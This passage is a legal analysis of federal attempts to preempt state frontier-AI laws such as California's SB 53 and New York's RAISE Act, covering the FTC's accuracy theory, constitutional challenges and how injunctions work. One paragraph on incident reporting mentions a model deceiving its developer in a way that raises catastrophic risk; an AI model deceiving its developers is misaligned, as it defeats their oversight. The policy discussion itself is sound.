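The Justice Department set up its task force on time, with a January 9 memo. That April, it moved to join a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law. This is its only known court action against a state AI law. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. That argument does not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which have no rules about discrimination.

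Proskauer (2026), another law firm, thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. It is unclear whether the task force was behind it, because the department did not answer when reporters asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Associated Press wrote in June that the administration had given no indication of going to court against a state AI law, which is true only if one excludes xAI's challenge to the Colorado law, a case the department joined but did not start.

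Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement for the law on May 14, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a late-November review of a year of preemption efforts, mentions no federal lawsuit except the one in Colorado.

### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone furthest in explaining how existing federal law might preempt state AI laws. The FTC says it voted 2-0 on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

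Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. The agency argues that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal therefore deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the FTC considers it "impliedly preempted" to that extent. The agency accepts that the Act has no express preemption clause. It also says that ordinary hallucinations, the false answers that models give because the technology is imperfect, are not deceptive in themselves.

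The main example is again Colorado, where the FTC fears that a developer who may be liable for discriminatory results will quietly adjust its model's answers to avoid them. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could avoid the problem by being open about what its model is for. Reed Smith read the proposal as requiring conspicuous and repeated disclosure, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

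This theory barely applies to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law prescribes what a model may answer. The FTC's best argument for applying it would rest on a framework in which a company promises that its model will refuse to help build biological weapons. Such a refusal steers the model away from what the user asked for, but it would be hard to call the steering secret, because the user can see the refusal and the state laws require the company to publish the safeguards behind it. A safeguard that made the model give worse answers without telling the user would be a closer case, though neither state requires one. Arnold & Porter also thinks that state rules on transparency and risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure to users.

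Critics filed objections before the comment period closed on July 31. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argued that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state consumer protection law, and is more likely to deceive people by breaking one. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) also accuse the FTC of trying to achieve through a policy statement what Congress had refused to enact. The Open Markets Institute's *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight* complains that the FTC has invented a conflict between federal and state law.

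Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) challenged the idea of accuracy, arguing that a language model has no neutral version from which a state law could depart. A model fresh from its first round of training is of little use for most tasks, so developers train it further, using human judgments about which answers are better. The groups add that those judgments are protected speech, and that the FTC could no more police them than it could make newspapers carry warnings about their editorial slant. The agency would probably reply that it targets misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

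The neutrality argument seems strong against a general standard of accuracy. It is weaker where a company breaks a specific promise about its product, and the FTC could pursue that company without any new legal theory. As of late November, the statement was still a proposal.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt a state law

The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, but not executive orders. An executive order instructs federal officials, and it can bind anyone else only as far as a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power.

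The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to consular help. Texas refused because its own rules barred a second round of court petitions. The Court sided with Texas, even though the president was trying to meet a treaty obligation. Executive Order 14365 does not carry out a treaty obligation, and it does not claim to cancel any state law. It tells officials to act "consistent with applicable law".

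Federal agencies can preempt state law only if Congress has given them the power to do so. A valid federal regulation displaces a conflicting state law just as a federal statute does, so most disputes are about whether the agency had authority to make the regulation. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC had told states how to calculate the declining value of telephone equipment, which affected what customers paid for local calls. The FCC argued that different state methods would frustrate its national policy. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC because the Communications Act left local rates to the states, and it wrote that an agency cannot preempt state law "unless and until Congress confers power upon it".

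*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) dealt with an agency that wanted no regulation, a position closer to the administration's on AI. The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic, and had forbidden states to adopt their own. To repeal the rules, it had decided that broadband belonged to a category over which it has little authority. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules, reasoning that an agency without authority to regulate a subject also lacks authority to stop states from regulating it. In 2022, the federal appeals court that covers California refused to block that state's own net neutrality law, for much the same reason.

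Both decisions weaken the case for the plan in section 6. The Communications Act gives the FCC power over services such as telephone, broadcasting and cable. It does not mention AI models, and training a model does not make a company a telephone carrier. The FCC cannot preempt state requirements for risk reports from AI developers unless it can find a provision that lets it require those reports itself. Its own reading of an unclear provision would not settle the matter, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of such provisions in 2024.

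The FCC has taken an interest in the subject without relying on section 6. In December 2025, EPIC and a group of state attorneys general filed objections in an FCC proceeding about barriers to building wireline networks. EPIC describes the proceeding as an attempt to preempt state AI policy. But the FCC's authority over wireline networks is a poor basis for overriding a law about biological weapons and stolen model weights.

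The FTC has a stronger legal basis because Congress gave it power over deception by most businesses, including AI companies, but that power does not extend beyond deception. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, pointed out that Section 5 does not expressly preempt any state law and that a state law is valid unless it is incompatible with Section 5. As Steptoe notes, the policy statement is guidance rather than a rule, so adopting it would not bind courts or states. To get a binding result, the FTC would have to go through a formal rulemaking or win a case against a company, and a judge could reject its theory either way.

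### How far funding conditions may go

Congress can make federal funding conditional on states changing their laws. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money and not amount to coercion. In 2012, the Court found that Congress had coerced states by threatening to take away all their existing Medicaid money, more than 10 percent of a typical state budget, unless they expanded the program.

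The executive branch has less freedom to set conditions on federal spending, because those conditions must come from Congress. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the appeals court covering California held that the president could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers, since Congress had not authorized that condition. The broadband condition has a similar weakness, because Congress created the program in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it, and the statute does not make funding depend on a state's AI laws.

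To address this objection, the order requires Commerce to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and AI applications that need fast networks. Commerce could also argue that the statute gives it some discretion over how states use money left after construction. That is a fair argument about what states may buy with the money, but a much less convincing reason to punish a state for an unrelated safety law. States also joined the program years before anyone proposed this condition.

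Coercion would probably not be the main issue for California. The state's entire share of the program was about $1.9 billion, less than 1 percent of its annual spending, so it could give up the money and keep SB 53.

Section 5(b) could have a more direct effect because it lets agencies ask a state for a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives a grant. If California signed one, developers could break SB 53 during that period without facing a state penalty. But SB 53 would still be law, since only the legislature could repeal it, and a board would still have to obey it.

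### The administration's case

The order does not itself preempt state law. It directs the government to bring lawsuits, manage grants and interpret statutes, which the executive branch does every day, so a challenge to the order as a whole is unlikely to succeed. The order therefore cannot change a developer's duties unless a court, Congress or a state cooperates.

In court, the administration would probably argue that a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one, which is a form of implied preemption. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could use this argument against Colorado by saying that the state's law pushes developers to change outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully.

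In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that presidential foreign policy preempted a California disclosure law. The law required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, which the Court found interfered with the president's agreements with Germany and other countries on compensating victims. The government could argue that SB 53 likewise interferes with national policy, since the order describes AI as a race with foreign adversaries.

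However, the insurance case rested on agreements with foreign governments about the very claims at issue. No such agreement covers what AI developers must tell California. In *Medellín*, the Court later treated that decision as part of a narrow line of cases about settling claims with other countries. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers".

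The argument that Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts state frontier AI laws fails because Congress passed that section to stop businesses from deceiving people. A state law that makes developers publish their safety practices and bans false statements about them helps do that. The administration wants a national policy of light regulation, but still no statute establishes one.

### What has changed for developers

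A large frontier developer owes California the same framework, disclosures and incident reports as when SB 53 took effect. A week after Trump signed the order, ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) concluded that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. Neither has acted against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The order has not discouraged the states much either. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after it, and the Illinois law passed almost unanimously. EPIC counted around 1,400 state AI bills in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 1,200 in all of 2025. California sued OpenAI in November, eleven months into the federal campaign.

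The clearest change is in Colorado, where developers now face lighter duties because the state replaced its own statute. The lawsuits may have sped up the legislature, but according to Proskauer, efforts to amend the law and delay its start were already under way.

If the FTC adopts its statement, developers will face a new federal risk in addition to their state duties. A company that steers its models toward goals its users do not expect might have to disclose this to them prominently or face an investigation. A developer could meet both federal and state requirements by telling users plainly what its models will refuse to do and keeping its published framework consistent with that.

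## The constitutional arguments against SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A court can strike down a state law as unconstitutional even if Congress and federal agencies never act. No court appears to have ruled on SB 53 or the RAISE Act yet. A challenger would mainly argue that the laws burden interstate trade, force companies to speak, and are preempted by existing federal law. Only the speech argument is a serious threat, and a November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws strengthened it. That argument endangers the published risk assessments much more than the duties to follow a framework and report incidents, which are most likely to matter in a suit against directors.

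### Burdens on interstate trade

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even where Congress has passed nothing. It mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses over out-of-state ones. SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat developers alike wherever they are based, and some of the companies that SB 53 burdens most, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are headquartered in California.

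Executive Order 14365 nevertheless names interstate commerce first among the grounds on which the Justice Department's task force may sue. The argument is that one large state should not set rules for the whole country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling pork from farms that confined breeding pigs in very small pens. California produces hardly any pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that many ordinary state laws, such as income tax and pollution laws, affect what people do in other states.

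After *Ross*, SB 53 is not invalid merely because a framework published on a company's website is visible in every state, or because much of the work it describes may happen in a data center in Tennessee or Texas. The Court left open challenges to laws that directly regulate dealings with no connection to the state. SB 53's rule on internal use comes closest to doing so, because a developer must send California summaries of the risk from models that it may run entirely outside the state. But California courts presume that the state's laws do not reach conduct wholly outside it, and would probably read the rule narrowly if they had to. New York mostly avoided the problem by covering only models with some link to the state.

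The producers also lost, though less decisively, under the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a law that treats everyone alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would show their origin, which would have required a new $200,000 packing plant. In *Ross*, six justices kept the test, and five thought the producers had described a substantial burden. The producers lost 5-4 because Justice Barrett, one of those five, did not think judges could weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty.

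A duty to publish a framework should pass *Pike* fairly easily. The major developers already published such documents before SB 53, so the added burden is mostly staff time, and the benefit is some reduction in the risk of mass death. A challenger could reply that most of the people protected live outside California, while only local benefits count under *Pike*, and that nobody has shown that publishing a framework makes a catastrophe less likely. These objections are reasonable, but they do not show that the burden is *clearly* excessive.

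Conflicting state laws would be a bigger problem. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and a truck could not have both. A developer can comply with both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because meeting New York's faster deadlines also meets California's. The constitutional argument against them would be much stronger if another state required a framework that violated either law.

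Lower courts have not been very receptive to interstate trade claims against disclosure laws. When business groups challenged California's climate disclosure laws, the trial judge dismissed these claims early, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Requirements*. But one such claim survived in a challenge to an Oregon law on drug-price reports, where the trial judge refused to rule for either side on it without a trial.

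### How courts test compelled disclosures

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. The outcome of a challenge often depends on which of three tests a judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes these tests. The examples below are from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

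| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that require particular statements | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Court blocked reports on content moderation (2024) |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary | Court upheld drug-price reports (2025) |
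| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | Court upheld notices about cell phone radiation (2019) |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that possibility. Courts later applied the test to many other factual disclosures, but some judges want to limit it to misleading advertising. A commentary by AEI also supports that limit, noting how much social media reports differ from lawyers' advertisements.

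The "uncontroversial" requirement has also become harder to meet. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice that mentioned abortion. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the danger. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so California can hardly rely on the lenient test for any disclosure that describes the size of that risk.

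California's most obvious problem is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and what they did about each. X Corp., the owner of Twitter (now X), sought an injunction. California replied that the law only required companies to disclose policies they already had. The trial judge agreed and applied *Zauderer*.

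The appeals court reversed, finding that the reports were not commercial speech because they made a company reveal its opinions on politically charged questions in categories that the state had chosen. The judges wrote that a company's terms of service may be commercial speech, but that its reasons for those terms are different. They applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed it because California had less intrusive ways to inform users. For instance, the state could have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories, without making them define those categories. The panel did not decide whether the state could require companies to describe their enforcement methods in general.

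The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's drug-pricing disclosure law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The law makes drug companies report costs, profits and the factors behind large price increases, including a written explanation. The court treated all of this as commercial speech because it concerned specific products on the market, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Judge Bea dissented in part, arguing that the state could not make companies explain their pricing strategy. Under *Stolfi*, a company's account of its own reasons can be commercial speech, which helps California defend SB 53 if a judge thinks disclosures about a frontier model are more like disclosures about a drug than statements about hate speech.

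### The climate disclosure ruling

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided a case closer to SB 53 than either of those. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and other business groups had sued over two 2023 California laws (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as SB 53, to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

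The court allowed California to require figures for a company's own emissions and the energy it buys. It treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny because they are facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors. The court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent under such reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But it found that California probably could not require figures for the emissions of suppliers and customers, which companies often have to estimate.

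SB 261 probably fails completely. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished records of past emissions from predictions about an uncertain future. The court also objected that companies had to judge how climate change should affect their business, a contested subject, within a framework the state prescribed. Under strict scrutiny, the state should have tried something less restrictive, such as encouraging voluntary reports or regulating emissions directly.

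The ruling decided only who was likely to win, and the panel was divided. WilmerHale expected further review, with a petition for rehearing due around November 23.

### Which parts of SB 53 are most exposed

The requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments is the most vulnerable to challenge, because companies can't write them without predicting events that have never happened. In a leaked draft order, the White House called SB 53 a law based on speculation, an objection similar to the one that succeeded against SB 261. The Ninth Circuit has also blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because it made companies give opinions about what was harmful.

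California has a good answer, however. SB 53 covers the risks that a company's own product poses to other people, while SB 261 covers the risks that climate change poses to the company. An SB 53 summary therefore looks more like product safety information, which courts have long let states require. SB 53 also lets developers reach their own conclusions, including that the risk is negligible, whereas the sellers in the glyphosate case had to print a warning they disputed. That distinction is of limited help to California, because the companies in *X Corp.* could also write whatever they believed.

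The summaries of risk from internal use are hard to connect to a commercial transaction because they may concern a model that nobody can buy. They go to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. This confidentiality reduces the public backlash that the *X Corp.* judges worried about, but it may not affect whether the summaries count as commercial speech.

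The frontier AI framework is somewhat safer from a First Amendment challenge because most of it describes what a company does, including its testing, its security and its use of outside evaluators. Companies published similar documents voluntarily, partly to win customers' trust, and an economic motive is one of the signs of commercial speech. But voluntary publication also hurts the state's case under strict scrutiny, because a challenger can argue that California didn't need a mandate. The thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous are the most vulnerable part, since a company has to decide what level of risk is acceptable and defend that choice in public.

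The duties to "implement" and "comply with" a framework regulate conduct, which matters for directors because the First Amendment does not stop a state from making a company carry out security checks. If a court blocked only the duty to publish, the two sides would dispute whether the duty to comply can stand alone, as they would under section 9 of the FRONTIER Act. SB 53's severability provision favors the state on this question, though a framework that nobody outside the company can read would be much harder to enforce.

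The incident reporting requirements should survive a constitutional challenge because the reports mostly concern past events involving the developer's own models, much like emissions figures. The exception is reporting that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, since someone has to judge how much the risk has risen. The state can still argue that it wants the facts about the deception, and that the judgment only determines which episodes are serious enough to report.

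The ban on false statements restricts speech rather than compelling it. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, so the state can punish a developer that lies to customers about its safeguards. But a statement about catastrophic risk can also be political. For example, a developer's chief executive might write an opinion article against regulation and claim that the company's models could never help anyone build a biological weapon. If California sued over the article, the company could rely on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that false statements do not lose all protection merely for being false. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would prevent most such cases, so a court would probably leave the ban in place and deal with hard cases one at a time.

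The same duties are probably safer in New York, because Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts there. The federal appeals court that covers New York has applied *Zauderer* to labels on lamps containing mercury and to calorie counts on restaurant menus, neither of which corrected a misleading advertisement. The disclosure statement that New York requires before a developer can operate should be easy to defend if it sticks to basic facts about the company. On the other hand, New York wants developers to describe their approach "in detail", and the more explanation a state demands, the more a framework resembles the reports in *X Corp.*

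### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The next major ruling will probably concern Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), California's law on training data. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a summary of the training data for each system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

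xAI sued as the law took effect. In its motion for an injunction, xAI argued that AB 2013 is too vague, that it compels speech, and that making the company reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It also argued that the law was really meant to root out bias in training data.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI the injunction on March 4, 2026. He rejected the bias argument because it rested on testimony by a supporter of the bill, not on the statute or anything a legislator had said. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, which he thought the Supreme Court had mostly limited to misleading advertising. He concluded that it was too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, but added that xAI had "a distinct possibility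 of prevailing on the merits" later.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, nine days after the climate ruling. xAI wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The court had not ruled as of November 28. The trial court has paused the rest of the case, and developers must still publish the summaries.

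Supporters of the law view the appeal as a test for AI transparency in general. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology made a similar argument in a brief that 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

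A loss for California in the AB 2013 case would hurt SB 53 more than a win would help it. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts about the data used to train a model. If the state cannot require that, it will struggle to defend making developers publish a judgment about how dangerous a model is. If it can, a challenger to SB 53 will argue that facts about training data are like emissions figures, while risk assessments are like the climate-risk reports required by SB 261.

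### Implied preemption without a federal AI statute

Without a federal statute on frontier AI, a challenger has little basis for claiming implied preemption. In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), oil companies argued that Congress had chosen a free market when it let federal price controls expire, so Puerto Rico could not regulate their prices. The Supreme Court disagreed, writing that there is no "federal pre-emption *in vacuo*". The same reasoning defeats the claim that Congress has left AI unregulated on purpose. The failed moratorium of 2025 does not help a challenger either, because a bill that did not pass is not law.

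A company could argue that the state laws conflict with federal statutes on related subjects, but similar challenges to other disclosure laws have had little success. Drug makers argued that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act preempted Oregon's price-reporting requirement, and the trial judge rejected the argument. It would be even weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. X Corp. relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for content moderation. The trial judge rejected that argument too, and the appeals court decided the case without ruling on it. In the climate case, the judge dismissed claims based on the Clean Air Act.

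The government's best precedent is probably *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the Supreme Court held that an injured driver could not use state law to demand airbags. The government might argue that it has deliberately chosen voluntary cooperation with AI developers. However, the regulators in *Geier* had issued a binding safety standard under authority from Congress. Nothing like that exists for frontier models, although a statute such as the FRONTIER Act would change this.

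### The Colorado suits, and a warning from Minnesota

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. xAI sued in April 2026, before the law took effect, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated equal protection. That argument had a stronger basis because the law also let companies use AI to increase diversity.

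Colorado replaced the law in May, before any judge had ruled. The new version, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). In October, the suit was still open, enforcement remained suspended, and the state was preparing detailed rules under the new law (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). Courts do not usually rule on repealed statutes, so xAI would have to redirect its claims to the new one. The FTC had a similar problem because its July proposal still relied on the old law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

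The case therefore set no precedent usable against SB 53. But it shows that a challenger can get much of what it wants without a judgment if the legislature already has doubts about the law. California and New York have shown fewer signs of such doubts.

The Justice Department has since backed xAI against another state, Minnesota. In July xAI challenged the state's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, arguing that it restricts too much lawful speech, and the department filed in support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge denied an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and asked for emergency relief three days before it took effect. xAI has appealed (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

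The same objection would apply to a developer that challenged SB 53 now, after almost a year of complying with it, or that waited until the last week of December to challenge the RAISE Act. In the Ninth Circuit, though, a company with a good First Amendment claim can more easily show urgent harm, because the court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable.

### How likely each challenge is to succeed

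In June 2026 Sokhansanj and Arnold judged that AI transparency laws "are not doomed" but that courts had become less predictable. The climate ruling has since weakened California's position. If it stands, a court seems about as likely as not to block SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries. A court is much less likely to block incident reporting or the duty to follow a framework. Reasonable people could disagree about the first estimate, because it depends on whether judges see a frontier model as a product with safety risks or as the subject of a political argument.

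The Knight Institute's position would protect nearly all of SB 53, because it would give states wide latitude to require disclosure of facts about commercial products. The narrow view of *Zauderer* would make even requirements to disclose plain facts harder to defend. According to AEI's commentary, that view would probably appeal to Justice Thomas, but Sokhansanj and Arnold call it a minority position.

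The interstate commerce argument is unlikely to succeed while the state laws remain compatible. The administration disagrees, and it could cite the four justices in *Ross* who would have let the pork producers continue their case. But those justices were considering a law that would have forced farmers across the country to rebuild their barns. Implied preemption is the least likely argument to succeed, as Arnold & Porter's reading of the FTC's theory suggested, and the administration has not yet named a statute that clearly conflicts with SB 53.

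## When a contested statute stops binding a company

A developer has to obey a state frontier AI law unless the Constitution or a valid federal statute overrides it or the state repeals it. An injunction stops the officials it names from enforcing the law, usually only against the company that won it. The statute remains in place, and a higher court may reverse the injunction. SB 53 currently belongs in the first row of the table below, and the RAISE Act will join it on January 1, 2027.

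| What has happened | Does the duty bind the company now? | Can the state seek penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| The president, an agency or members of Congress have criticized the law | Yes | Yes |
| Someone has challenged it in court, but no judge has blocked it | Yes | Yes, though the company can raise the same objections as a defense |
| A court has blocked enforcement against another company | Yes | Yes, with the same defense available |
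| A court has blocked enforcement against this company | Yes, if the law turns out to be valid | Not while the order lasts |
| Congress has barred enforcement for a fixed period | Probably | Not during the period, but probably afterward |
| Congress has displaced the duty itself | No, from the date the federal law sets | Not for later conduct; for earlier violations, it depends on the wording |
| A higher court has reversed this company's injunction | Yes | Yes for new violations; unsettled for those committed under the injunction |

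### Why a court order does not erase a statute

Mitchell (2018) argues in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* that courts have no power to "strike down" a law, though lawyers and journalists often say they do. A court can refuse to apply a statute in the case before it and can order officials not to enforce it, but only the legislature can repeal it. Mitchell compares an injunction to a president's instruction not to enforce a law he thinks is unconstitutional. A later president can withdraw the instruction and prosecute people who broke the law in the meantime.

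For example, the Supreme Court held Washington, D.C.'s minimum wage law for women unconstitutional in 1923 and overruled that decision in 1937. The Attorney General then advised that the law was in force again, although Congress had not passed it again.

Lindley (2026), in *Remedial Limits, Constitutional Adjudications, and the Balance of Powers*, agrees that judges cannot nullify statutes. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes a case in which the federal appeals court that covers Texas also relied on Mitchell's article. Houston had kept an ordinance on the books for nearly 20 years after the Supreme Court rejected a similar law from another state. The city argued that nobody could challenge an ordinance it could not constitutionally enforce, but the court let the challenge go ahead. Similarly, a ruling against the Illinois frontier AI law would leave SB 53 in place.

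Some older Supreme Court opinions put it differently. One from 1879 describes an unconstitutional law as void and "as no law". This is compatible with most of what Mitchell argues. If a statute conflicts with the Constitution, it never imposed a valid duty, whether or not anyone sued, but if it doesn't, the duty existed all along, even while a judge was blocking enforcement. A judge grants a preliminary injunction early in a case, based on an estimate of who will probably win, so a company may not learn for years whether it had a duty while the injunction was in force.

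### Whom an injunction protects

In 2025, three federal judges blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The government asked the Supreme Court to limit those injunctions to the people and groups that had sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Court mostly agreed, holding that Congress has probably never given federal judges the power to issue "universal" injunctions. It found that orders from English and early American courts protected only the parties. The opinion quotes a 1975 case in which the Court said that a federal court cannot interfere with a contested statute "except with respect to the particular federal plaintiffs".

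If one developer won an injunction against SB 53, its competitors would still have to comply. They could bring their own suits and cite the first ruling, and a published Ninth Circuit decision would make those suits easy to win in California's federal courts. But the attorney general could sue a competitor in state court, where judges give weight to Ninth Circuit rulings on the Constitution but don't have to follow them.

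There are a few ways around the limit. A judge can certify a class action, which makes companies in a similar position part of the case. A trade association can sue for its members, so a developer should check whether it belongs to the group that won. Judges may also give the plaintiff "complete relief", even if that helps others. A commentator at Just Security argues that this still lets courts protect outsiders when the plaintiff's own relief depends on it. That would rarely be true for a developer challenging SB 53, because an order stopping the attorney general from enforcing the law against that developer would be enough.

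A suit by the United States could turn out very differently, because a win could free every developer from SB 53 at once. The Justice Department would argue that California interferes with national policy whenever it enforces the law against anyone, so only a complete ban on enforcement would cure the injury. When the department sued Arizona over its immigration law in 2010, the trial judge blocked several provisions for everybody. *CASA* did not involve a federal suit against a state, though the Court recognized, in a passage that FindLaw reproduces, that complete relief is a more complicated question when the plaintiff is a government. A company would therefore have to read the order to know whether it was covered.

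Injunctions also bind only certain defendants. To block SB 53's civil penalties, a company needs to sue only the attorney general. In New York, it would have to sue both the attorney general and the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also lets safety staff sue over retaliation, and an order against the attorney general would not stop those suits.

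### California's two climate laws

In August 2025, a trial judge refused to block either of two California climate disclosure laws challenged in the same suit. That November, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261, which covers financial risk from climate change, during the appeal, but let the state keep enforcing SB 253, which covers emissions. The first SB 261 reports had been due six weeks later, on January 1, 2026.

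The California Air Resources Board, which runs both programs, announced that it would not enforce the January deadline against any company and would set a new date after the appeal if appropriate. It went ahead with SB 253 and set August 10, 2026, as the deadline for companies' first emissions figures. A company that had stopped preparing for both laws because they were being challenged in court would have been unprepared for the binding August deadline. The Ninth Circuit's fuller decision in November 2026 kept most of this difference between the two laws.

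The agency's announcement covered companies that had not joined the lawsuit and did not belong to the business groups that filed it. Those companies relied on the state's decision about enforcement, which is less secure than an injunction of their own because an agency can reverse that decision more easily than a company can get a court order.

California's attorney general could make a similar announcement if a court blocked part of SB 53. But he does not have to, and developers should not count on it given his November suit against OpenAI.

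### What happens if a higher court reverses the injunction

Suppose a developer wins a preliminary injunction in March 2027 against SB 53's requirement to publish risk summaries. In June it releases a new model without a summary, and in early 2028 it loses on appeal. The developer clearly has to publish summaries from then on, but it is much less clear whether the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for the June release.

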